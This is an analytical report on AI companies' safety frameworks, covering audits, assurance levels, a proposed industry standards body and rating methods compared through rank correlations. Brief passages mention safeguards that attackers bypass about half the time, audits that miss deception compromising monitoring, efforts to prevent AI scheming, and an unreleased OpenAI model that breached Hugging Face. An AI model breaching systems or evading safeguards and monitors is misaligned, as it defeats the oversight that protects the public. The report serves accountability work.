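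The finding groups together changes of very different sizes. Anthropic gave up a real commitment. Google DeepMind removed a statement that its response "may involve" putting release or development on hold, which it had never promised to do. A reader who treats the four companies as equal offenders will overestimate how much Google DeepMind had promised.

The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But these proposals would take effect only if several well-resourced companies, including some in the United States and China, agreed to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. The companies haven't defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it, or who would decide, so no company could violate the proposals as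 they stand.

### The case for flexibility

Rigid promises could plausibly distort risk assessment. Suppose a company must pause for six months whenever a model crosses a threshold. The staff who test the model know that a positive result would trigger the pause, and many results are open to interpretation, so they might decide that a borderline model falls just short. If the response were more flexible, they could report that the model had probably crossed the threshold and discuss which safeguards would be proportionate.

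However, discretion moves much of this pressure from the testers to the executives, who have at least as much reason to want the model released. A better remedy is to have people who would lose nothing from a pause decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

Early thresholds may also be wrong. A company that wrote its thresholds in 2023 had never seen the models of 2026, and could have put a limit on something that turned out to be harmless. Google DeepMind similarly says that it can't always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier, so it may choose them when a model reaches the threshold. This is sensible for technical details such as the design of a misuse filter, but less convincing for how well the filter must work, which the company could decide in advance.

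Companies with discretion can also be cautious, as OpenAI was when it restricted Astra before it was sure the model had crossed a threshold. But a company with the same discretion and more commercial pressure could have waited for proof before restricting the model.

How much flexibility is acceptable depends on what a framework is for. Stelling and colleagues distinguish between helping a company learn to manage risks and letting outsiders hold it to account. Loose wording suits learning because the company can change course as it finds out what works. It is a serious weakness when outsiders use the framework to hold the company to account, as regulators in California and the European Union increasingly do. The researchers conclude that current frameworks are better suited to learning.

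A company can serve both purposes if it keeps the content of its framework flexible but follows a strict process for changing it. It could keep the right to revise any threshold, but promise to publish the old and new wording side by side, give its reasons, and wait 30 days before the change takes effect. It could also promise to judge any model already in testing by the old version. Under these rules, xAI could still have dropped the cyber thresholds that Grok 4 had exceeded, but it would have had to explain why and judge Grok 4 by them first.

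## Outside verification of commitments

A company can make a firm commitment and then break it without anyone outside noticing. Verification means someone independent of the decision-makers checks whether the company kept its commitment or whether a safeguard works. What they find depends on what they examine and how much the company lets them see.

### Four kinds of check

Suppose the company in the invented cyberattack example promises to run its network test before every release and to meet its safeguard threshold if a model crosses the capability threshold. Outsiders could check this promise at four depths.

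| Check | What the checker does | Access needed | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text check | Confirms that the framework has both thresholds and a clear duty to act on them | The published framework | Whether the company does any of it |
| Procedure check | Confirms that staff ran the network test before release and reported the real result | Test logs, release decisions, staff interviews | A useless test or safeguard that staff used exactly as planned |
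| Safeguard test | Has skilled attackers try to get past the safeguards and counts how many succeed | The model with its safeguards, and ideally a version without them | Attacks the testers didn't think of, and models they never saw |
| Risk review | Asks whether 20 criminal groups a year is a realistic estimate, or whether 100 would be closer | The full risk assessment and the evidence behind it | Facts the company withheld, and dangers nobody understands yet |

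SaferAI's ratings assess the text of companies' frameworks. Checking whether a company follows its procedures is also very different from testing its safeguards, because a company can follow its own process fully and still release a model with weak protections. In a November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues reported that sophisticated attackers could still bypass models' safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. A safeguard test with too few attempts can also mislead. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a tester who tried only once would get through about 7% of the time, and the safeguards would look much stronger than they were.

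A company can pass a deeper check and still fail a shallower one. For example, its safeguards might work well even though staff skipped the scheduled network test. Skipping the test would matter because the next model might be far more capable, and nobody would have measured it.

### Audit promises in the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored companies separately on external audit and on internal audit, in which auditors work for the company but not for the teams they check. The table shows the eight companies that the researchers credited with at least some mention of outside review.

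| Company | External audit | Internal audit | Outside checking in the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 90% | 10% or 25% | Yearly audit of compliance, plus expert advice |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 75% | 25% | Roughly yearly review of procedure |
| OpenAI | 50% | 0% | Validation of security controls, stress tests of safeguards |
| Cohere | 25% | 0% | Attempts to break into its systems, and red teaming |
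| Microsoft | 10% | 50% | No concrete commitment |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | Possible use of outside experts |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | Possible use of outside experts |
| xAI | 10% | 10% | Possible use of outside experts, with their level of access specified |

The two highest scores for external audit are for procedure checks. Anthropic limited its review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written a safeguards report on time without checking whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI promises deeper checks but no audit of whether it follows its framework, and it commits to outside evaluation of its safeguards only if it considers this necessary and good testers are available. A rater who cared most about results might still put OpenAI's promise above G42's.

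Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Stelling and colleagues write "nine" in one place, but they give only seven companies a score of 0%. They also give two different figures for G42. Microsoft scored highest because it subjects its framework to independent internal audit, though it doesn't make clear whether the auditors examine the risks themselves or only compliance.

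All twelve companies scored 0% on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Without this promise, the others can lose much of their value. If a company hires ten testers, five of them find serious weaknesses, and the company lets only the other five publish, the public sees only clean reports, even though every tester was honest.

Anthropic has since addressed the deepest kind of check in version 3 of its framework, where it writes that it aims to have "credible, independent external parties" review its risk reports. The document has sections on how to select reviewers, when they get access and what their reviews contain. In version 3.2, from April 2026, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, to request such a review and approve the reviewers. This makes it harder for executives to pick friendly reviewers, although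 the trust is part of Anthropic's governance.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with committing to third-party audits and urged Google DeepMind and Meta to set up audits of their frameworks. But neither G42 nor Anthropic appears to have published the results of a compliance audit. The audits may well have taken place, but outsiders can't use them to judge either company without reading at least the conclusions.

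### Whether companies keep their promises

Without published audits, researchers have to judge companies' conduct from public evidence. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* for eight commitments that 15 companies made to the US government in 2023 and Apple made in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what models can do.

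The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes/no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every item independently. They agreed 76% of the time and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). The average was 53%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

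Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored 0%. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because with 11 scores of 0% and none above 67%, the average can't exceed 21%.

A company that scored zero may have protected its model weights. The companies had promised to secure the weights but not to publish how, and a detailed description of the defences could help a thief. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 67%, so a company can evidently disclose something useful about its security without revealing much detail.

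Some of the high scores are equally hard to interpret. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no models that generate audio or images and mostly got the points automatically. All 16 earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government consortium. Coverage scores similarly give points for a bare mention.

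The study therefore measures how well companies document their conduct more than the conduct itself. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them. They also suggest that companies report after about six months on what they have done.

Stelling and colleagues cite xAI's missing model card for Grok 4 as an example of a company not following through on its commitments. Anyone could see that xAI hadn't published the card, but an outsider couldn't tell whether it had skipped the tests or had run them and kept the results private. An auditor with access to the test logs could have found out quickly.

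It is also debatable whether xAI's promise covered Grok 4, because the draft framework at the time excluded models already in development. An auditor could have checked when work on Grok 4 began.

When outside testers find a danger, the company may not act on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, November 2026) covers 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. The researchers extracted 1,120 findings about frontier models and classified 211 of them as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a safety hazard by the standards of companies' own frameworks.

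The researchers could find no specific and proportionate public response to 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. A response could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but had taken binding action in only one case.

The 86% figure probably overstates how often companies ignore warnings. The researchers counted a response only if the company documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding, so a quiet fix would count as no response. But a quiet fix leaves customers and other developers unsure whether the danger has gone. Raters should therefore give more credit for a promise of outside testing if the company also promises to respond publicly to serious findings by a deadline.

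### Levels of assurance

An audit's value also depends on how much the auditor has to rely on the company's word. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to make that reliance explicit. The costs below are their estimates, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Time | Access | Can detect | Can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
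| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its programming interface, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the model's internals, logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Sloppiness, cherry-picked test results | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
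| 3, high | Several years | All models, staff and decisions | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade detection | Several million dollars a year |

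An auditor can do the same kind of check at different levels. In a procedure check at level 1, the auditor reads the company's documents and interviews key staff about who reports to whom. At level 2, the auditor also examines release checklists and decision records, repeats a sample of the company's own tests, and confirms that the tested model is the one customers use. A promise of "an annual audit" could mean either level, so a rater needs to know what access the auditor gets.

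Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the peak of current practice. They recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year and thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate audit of one model can be misleading about the company as a whole. A developer may have research models, customised versions and internal tools that are riskier than its public product. The OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face was unreleased, so an audit limited to OpenAI's public products would have missed it. An audit can also go out of date within days if the company relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the conditions on which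 a conclusion depends and to withdraw the conclusion if those conditions change.

Some of the paper's authors have a stake in more auditing. Several work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported that Brundage launched an institute to promote external audits as the paper came out. But the authors are open about what each level of audit would miss, and the level they consider achievable now is the one at which auditors can show the least.

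Some company leaders now support much deeper access. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for companies to give teams of outside evaluators "employee-like access" to check whether the companies were following their safety practices and commitments. Depending on the details, this could come close to level 3.

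### Independence, confidentiality and cost

An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues point out that making the fee independent of the result isn't enough, because the auditor may still hope for another contract or continued access. In other fields, a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor that specialised in frontier AI would find it hard to stay below these thresholds. With six equal clients, it would get almost 17% of its income from each. It would need at least 11 to bring each client's share below 10%, nearly as many as the twelve companies in SaferAI's study.

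Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, impose waiting periods on people who move between auditors and AI companies, and keep auditing strictly separate from consulting. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework and later scored it, so it would have had trouble meeting the rule on consulting if its study had been an audit. Few people are qualified to do this work, so such overlaps will be hard to avoid, and auditors should at least disclose them.

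Who pays the auditor is the more important problem. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay. AI companies could, for example, pay into a common fund that assigns the auditors, so no auditor would depend on pleasing a particular client.

Elon Musk has proposed that AI companies test each other's models before release, according to Rubio-Licht. Rivals have the expertise, but they might exaggerate a competitor's problems or go easy on it in the hope of similar treatment. Companies would also be especially reluctant to show their secrets to rivals.

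Companies have good reasons for secrecy. Model weights and training methods are valuable to competitors and thieves, and detailed test results on biological weapons could help an attacker. Other industries have found ways to limit the risks of sharing confidential information. During mergers, for instance, companies let a small "clean team" see it and keep that team out of decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could work under similar controls, such as on the company's premises or on monitored devices.

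Auditors also have secrets to protect, because a company that sees their test questions can train its model on them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides' secrets, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Confidentiality justifies redacting parts of an audit report, but not keeping the whole audit secret. A company can nearly always reveal who carried out the audit, what it covered, how much access the auditors had and what they concluded.

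Cost is the weakest of the three objections for the largest developers. At $1 million per audit, auditing all twelve companies in SaferAI's study at level 2 would cost $12 million a year. That is little for companies that spend billions of dollars on computing, though a small developer could struggle to pay its share. Time and expertise are scarcer than money. A level 2 audit takes months, and a company might release several models in that time. Brundage and colleagues would therefore review governance and security once or twice a year, check major releases and incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes daily.

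### The proposed standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an organisation that could set common rules for audits. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body in July 2026, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises brokers in the United States. On September 15, The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the work was under way. According to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea.

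*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the three companies first wanted federal oversight. By late September they had decided to go ahead without it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It does not appear to have launched by early December.

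The fullest public account of the plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) is 李's Chinese-language report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors, and work out how companies should put their earlier voluntary commitments into practice. The planners had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself, which a US government centre already does to some extent. They didn't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments.

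SAFA could make audits much easier to compare. If every auditor used the same criteria, a rater could see that one company had passed a level 2 procedure check and another only a level 1 safeguard test. SAFA could also reduce the problem of payment by assigning auditors to companies.

However, the companies would set the qualifications for their own auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA, the model for the plan, and most brokers must belong to FINRA by law. Under the September plan, SAFA would have no government supervisor, and membership would be voluntary. A company that disliked a finding could leave, unless its customers or insurers insisted on an audit.

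Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour alone. She wants companies to be required to fix the problems testers find, and she wants channels for telling the relevant outsiders about failed checks. Most of the serious findings in the Belfer Center's study had no documented response, which supports her view. SAFA could write both requirements into its membership rules even without government backing. It could also require members to let evaluators publish what they find, which none of the twelve companies had promised to do.

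## Whether coverage predicts depth in published ratings

If the companies that name the most hazards also wrote the strongest commitments, a rater could count hazard categories and get roughly the ranking that took SaferAI 780 judgements. SaferAI's scores make this testable because they measure coverage separately from most of what makes up depth.

### Coverage and depth across twelve companies

The coverage column below gives each company's score on criterion 1.1.1, which measures how well its framework covers known risks. The other columns give dimension scores from the study by Stelling and colleagues. The fourth dimension, risk identification, would be a poor measure of depth because it includes the coverage criterion.

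| Company | Coverage | Risk analysis | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| xAI | 50% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Magic | 50% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| G42 | 25% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 25% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 13% | 28% | 24% |
| Amazon | 25% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
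| NVIDIA | 25% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Naver | 25% | 7% | 8% | 17% |
| Cohere | 10% | 5% | 12% | 7% |

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have the same coverage score, but OpenAI's governance score is more than three times Google DeepMind's. The six companies with 25% coverage have scores from 7% to 27% on risk analysis and from 15% to 38% on governance.

A Spearman rank correlation puts a number on how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if the order is identical, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Companies with equal scores share the average of the places they fill, so the six at 25% fill places 2 to 7 from the bottom and each get a rank of 4.5. If aᵢ is a company's rank on coverage and bᵢ its rank on another dimension, and the average rank is 6.5, then:

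ρ = Σ(aᵢ − 6.5)(bᵢ − 6.5) / √[Σ(aᵢ − 6.5)² × Σ(bᵢ − 6.5)²]

The correlation between coverage and risk analysis is 91 / √(123 × 141) = 0.69. Stelling and colleagues don't report these correlations, so the figures below are new calculations from their scores.

| Coverage compared with | All twelve companies | Without Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Risk treatment | 0.30 | 0.26 |
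| Risk governance | 0.13 | −0.16 |
| Average of the three | 0.32 | 0.10 |

Coverage predicts risk analysis fairly well, risk treatment weakly and governance hardly at all. Much of its apparent link with overall depth comes from Cohere, which is last in three of the four columns. Among the other eleven companies, coverage is almost unrelated to the average of the three dimensions.

Twelve companies are very few for this kind of analysis. If coverage and depth were unrelated, a correlation of about 0.59 or stronger, positive or negative, would still occur by chance roughly one time in 20. Only the correlation for risk analysis exceeds that threshold, and without Cohere it falls slightly short of the higher threshold for eleven companies. The coverage ranking is also very coarse, since half the companies share one score.

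Small discrepancies within the study matter less. Its appendix gives different risk analysis scores for OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, which would lower the risk analysis correlation from 0.69 to 0.59. Its discussion section gives slightly different governance scores for several companies, which would raise the governance correlation from 0.13 to 0.16. All the scores come from one group of raters judging text, which is a bigger limit because a different group might find a different pattern.

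### The same companies at two dates

Comparing a company's scores before and after a revision gives some evidence of what happens to its framework when it adds hazards. Correlations between companies can't show this. Three Future of Life Institute documents give SaferAI's July 2025 scores for five companies: *Indicator Risk Identification*, *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* and *Indicator Risk Governance* (all 2025). Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks between that round and the March 2026 study. Stelling and colleagues mention no revisions by the other three companies during their analysis.

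| Company | Revised between rounds | Coverage | Risk analysis | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 25% → 75% | 31% → 21% | 16% → 11% |
| xAI | Yes | 25% → 50% | 31% → 21% | 23% → 16% |
| Anthropic | No | 50% → 50% | 26% → 21% | 48% → 49% |
| OpenAI | No | 50% → 75% | 34% → 28% | 38% → 35% |
| Meta | No | 25% → 25% | 36% → 27% | 15% → 15% |

Google DeepMind and xAI, the two companies that revised their frameworks, gained on coverage and lost on the other two dimensions. Each lost 10 points in risk analysis, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also lost between 5 and 9 points there without revising theirs. This suggests that the raters had become stricter, which probably explains most of the fall in risk analysis for Google DeepMind and xAI. The fall is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the two companies traded depth for breadth.

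The governance scores are better evidence. Google DeepMind lost 5 points and xAI lost 7, while the other three companies changed by 3 points or less. Both drops fit the companies' revisions, in which Google DeepMind stopped naming its review councils and xAI replaced "would" with "may". But two revised frameworks are too few to conclude that adding hazards usually reduces depth.

OpenAI's document did not change between the two rounds, but its coverage score rose by 25 points and its score for justifying exclusions rose from 10% to 50%. The 25-point rise is as large as the gap between xAI and Google DeepMind in the current coverage scores. Stelling and colleagues say they keep their method fixed over time, so the raters may have read the same passages more generously.

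### What the weights reward

The coverage criterion makes up only 5% of SaferAI's total score, so a company with a perfect list of hazards and nothing else would score less than Cohere's 8%.

But the 65 criteria are also a list, and a company can cover them thinly. A framework with one vague sentence on each of the 65 subjects could score 10% overall, ahead of Cohere and level with Naver. With 25% on every criterion, still only a partial treatment, a company would beat all but Anthropic and OpenAI. (G42's total is 24% in the main results and 25% in the appendix, so it might tie.)

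Another company could reach the same 25% by scoring 75% on criteria that carry a third of the weight and zero on the rest. It might have strong thresholds and outside testing but no board oversight or whistleblower policy. The two frameworks would be very different to enforce, but a reader who saw only the totals couldn't tell them apart.

Two invented frameworks, Broad and Deep, illustrate the effect of the weights. Broad covers all five hazards on a list in little detail, while Deep covers only two but makes much stronger commitments on them.

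| Component | Broad | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 40% |
| Thresholds | 20% | 70% |
| Binding wording | 30% | 80% |
| Verification | 10% | 60% |
| Average of the last three (depth) | 20% | 70% |

The total depends on the weight w that the rater gives to coverage, with the remaining weight going to depth:

Total = w × coverage + (1 − w) × depth

| Weight on coverage | Broad | Deep | Higher total |
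|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, as in SaferAI's total | 24% | 68.5% | Deep |
| 25%, equal weight for all four components | 40% | 62.5% | Deep |
| 60% | 68% | 52% | Broad |

If Broad leads by c points on coverage and Deep leads by d points on depth, the two tie when coverage's share of the total weight is d/(c + d). Here c is 60 and d is 50, so Broad ranks first once coverage carries more than about 45% of the weight.

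This result depends on how the rater measures depth. Deep's 70% is its average for the two hazards it covers. A rater could instead average over all five hazards and give Deep zero for the three it leaves out, which would lower its depth score to 28%. Broad would then overtake Deep if coverage had more than 12% of the total weight, and would win by 40% to 31% under equal weights.

The second method counts each missing hazard twice, once under coverage and once under depth. A rater who publishes a separate coverage score should therefore measure depth only for the hazards that a company addresses. Several of SaferAI's criteria depend on whether a company has defined something "for all risks", which could mean every risk on the rater's list or every risk in the framework. The choice can matter more than a large change in the weights, and readers of a total score would probably not notice it.

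### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index rates much more than the text of a framework. Its 37 indicators, in six domains, also cover test results, lawsuits, military contracts, research and whistleblower protection. Safety frameworks are one domain, so they determine only a sixth of a company's overall grade.

The institute's staff collected the evidence, and the expert panel gave each company a letter grade in each domain, though not every expert graded every domain. The experts used absolute standards, and the indicators within a domain had no fixed weights, so one expert could give the most weight to thresholds and another to audits. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the domains to get the overall score. It publishes some of the experts' comments but keeps their individual grades confidential.

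The index gives some credit for breadth. It lists as progress that Google DeepMind added manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment to its framework. Two experts also singled out OpenAI for testing the broadest range of risks. But the institute's recommendations to Google DeepMind, such as measurable thresholds and an independent audit, mostly concern depth, and the panel gave the company only a C for its framework. Nobody can calculate how much the added hazards contributed to that C, because the experts set their own weights.

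The lower grades are harder to interpret. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- for safety frameworks although neither has published one. The institute says they got some credit for having dedicated safety teams. xAI, which has a framework, got a D. We can learn little from that comparison about how much a published framework is worth.

Mistral came last overall and told Axios that the index penalises open-source work like its own. Businesses can download Mistral's models, and the company argues that they can add the safety controls their situation requires. This is a reasonable objection to grading Mistral on controls that only a company hosting its own models could operate. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has no safety framework, since a developer can still test for dangerous abilities and say which results would stop it from releasing a model's weights.

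### AI Lab Watch and the Alaga rubric

AI Lab Watch is a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman that rates what companies do about extreme risks. In the July 2025 version, AI Lab Watch (2025) had seven categories with fixed weights:

| Category | Weight | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 1% |
| Preventing scheming by AI systems | 21% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 56% | 28% |
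| Preventing misuse | 12% | 4% | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 13% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 26% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 21% | 5% |

Stelling and colleagues cite 20% for Google DeepMind and contrast these scores with their own, which put Meta ahead by 21% to 20%. They explain that Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's uses more discretionary wording.

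Two categories account for most of Google DeepMind's 16-point lead over Meta on AI Lab Watch. Risk assessment, which covers whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, contributes 7.6 points, and safety research contributes 3.9. Google DeepMind could earn most of its lead without having a safety framework, so the two ratings don't contradict each other. SaferAI's raters found Meta's promises slightly more complete, and Stein-Perlman found that Google DeepMind did far more.

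*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes judging frameworks by seven criteria and 21 indicators. A framework gets one of six grades on each criterion, with A as the gold standard. The paper suggests applying the rubric through surveys, Delphi studies (in which experts revise their judgements over several rounds) or audits. Stelling and colleagues (2026) describe the rubric as a proposal that its creators had not applied to any framework.

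Broad criteria leave more room for judgement. Stelling and colleagues complain that a term like "robustness" leaves open what a company must do to satisfy it, so they use 65 narrower criteria. But a rater who asks whether a framework is robust can mark down a company that meets every narrow criterion with weak commitments. SaferAI's raters would have trouble doing this because they don't judge the quality of a process. Stelling and colleagues expect a framework that does well on their criteria to do well on broader rubrics too, but nobody appears to have tested this.

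### Why the ratings disagree

Five companies appear in SaferAI's study, AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute's index.

| Company | SaferAI total | AI Lab Watch total | Future of Life Institute overall score | Future of Life Institute grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 27% | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 17% | 2.28 | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 5% | 1.32 | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 2.01 | C |
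| xAI | 16% | 3% | 0.65 | D |

All three ratings put Anthropic first and xAI last, but they order the three companies in between differently. The rank correlation is 0.7 between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch and 0.9 for the other two pairs. With only five companies, swapping two of them can change the correlation a lot.

Investors have the same problem with ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. MIT Sloan reported an average correlation of 0.61 between the ratings of five agencies. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) divided the disagreement among six agencies into three parts: which subjects they include (scope), how they assess the same subject (measurement) and how much importance they give it (weight). Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

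Nobody has done the same calculation for AI safety ratings, but the disagreement over Google DeepMind and Meta includes examples of each. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch differ mainly in scope, because SaferAI rates promises and AI Lab Watch mostly rates actions. For safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's four dimensions and drew on its evidence. The institute's experts still put Google DeepMind above Meta, so they must have read or weighted the evidence differently. Timing is another source of disagreement, because companies revise their frameworks often and the institute's experts were looking at newer texts, collected until June 2026.

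Weights have little effect on companies' ranking when one company is well ahead on most measures. If all seven of AI Lab Watch's categories counted equally, Google DeepMind would score 20% and Meta 4%, and the order of the companies would stay the same except that xAI would tie with Meta. Weights have more effect when scores are close. If risk treatment made up half of SaferAI's total and the other three dimensions a sixth each, Google DeepMind would score 22.5% and Meta 20.8%, reversing their order.

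How much a rating rewards coverage can still matter despite the low figure for weight. A rater who only counts hazards leaves thresholds, wording and verification out of the rating, which is a difference in scope rather than weight. The ESG agencies presumably all included a wide range of subjects, so their weights varied much less than the 5% and 60% in the example of Broad and Deep.

Berg and colleagues also found a rater effect, in which an agency's overall opinion of a company influenced its scores on specific subjects. Such an effect could explain part of the correlation between coverage and risk analysis, because the same SaferAI researcher initially assessed both. A different researcher initially assessed governance, which has almost no correlation with coverage. However, the first researcher also assessed risk treatment, which correlates only weakly with coverage, so the rater effect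 is probably not the whole explanation.

The Future of Life Institute's panel may be more exposed to this effect, because an expert who has formed a low opinion of a company gives it one grade for a whole domain. Anthropic leads five of the six domains. It may well deserve to, but the published grades don't show whether a good reputation helped. The institute could reduce the risk by having each expert grade only one domain. Hiding the companies' identities would be harder, since anyone who knows the field would quickly recognise Anthropic's framework.

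Berg (2025), in *Aggregate Confusion*, argues that ESG ratings will keep diverging because, unlike credit ratings, they have no single measurable outcome. A credit agency can eventually see which borrowers defaulted. Raters of safety frameworks are even worse off than ESG raters, because the catastrophes that frameworks are meant to prevent are rare or have never happened. These raters can't check whether coverage, thresholds or audits best predicted safety, so they have no empirical way to decide how much weight to give each.

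### Minimum scores

A rating could require a minimum score in every dimension instead of using a simple total, so that a company could not make up for a serious weakness with a strength elsewhere. With a minimum of 20% in each of SaferAI's dimensions, only Anthropic and OpenAI would pass. G42, third overall, would fail on risk identification and risk analysis. At 25%, only OpenAI would pass, because Anthropic scored 21% on risk analysis.

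Ranking companies by their lowest dimension score changes the order considerably. OpenAI comes first with 28% and Anthropic second with 21%. xAI's total is twice Cohere's, but the two tie for last place because xAI scored only 5% on risk treatment. That score reflects xAI's framework more fairly than its total of 16%, since covering hazards and describing how they might lead to harm is of limited use without safeguards.

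Companies could game a minimum by putting all their effort into their weakest dimension and stopping just above the threshold. A perfect list of hazards would alone meet the 20% minimum for risk identification, because the coverage criterion makes up exactly 20% of that dimension. Raters should therefore set minimums for the criteria they consider essential, such as external audit, as well as for whole dimensions. They should also not treat a company at 19% as very different from one at 21%, given how much OpenAI's scores moved between rounds.

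A minimum can also be unfair if the rater applies it to the wrong subject. A company that can't yet state a numerical risk tolerance, because nobody knows how to estimate the risk, would fail however good its safeguards were. A strict minimum for numerical risk tolerance would currently fail every company in SaferAI's study.

### Separate profiles

Raters could also publish the component scores side by side, without a total. A profile of Google DeepMind would show 75% for coverage and 11% for governance, and readers could decide which matters more. A government worried about an unlisted hazard needs a different score from a customer who wants an audited supplier. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) advises business customers to ask suppliers for test results, incident procedures and explanations of any changed commitments, rather than rely on the institute's grades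 alone.

METR has published no scores. Instead, it lists nine elements that frameworks have in common, such as conditions for halting development and plans for updating the policy. The list is useful for finding out what a framework contains, but a firm commitment to pause and a vague one can count as the same element.

Stein-Perlman also wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025) that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" in his own scorecard, which he mostly saw as a collection of information. When a commenter asked why the site then had so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and that he knew of no good way to play them down without losing their value. Another commenter, who had worked on the site's design, said the numbers helped readers find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose.

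Few people will read the 100,000 words behind SaferAI's scores, and journalists will probably add up the component scores if the rater doesn't. A total is a reasonable introduction to the details as long as the rater publishes the components and shows how the ranking changes under other weights. For close pairs such as Meta and Google DeepMind, reporting a tie would be more honest.

A company could mislead readers by quoting only its best column from a profile. Google DeepMind, for example, could truthfully announce that it shared first place for coverage and not mention governance. The rater can't prevent this, but can make it less effective by choosing columns that mean little on their own.

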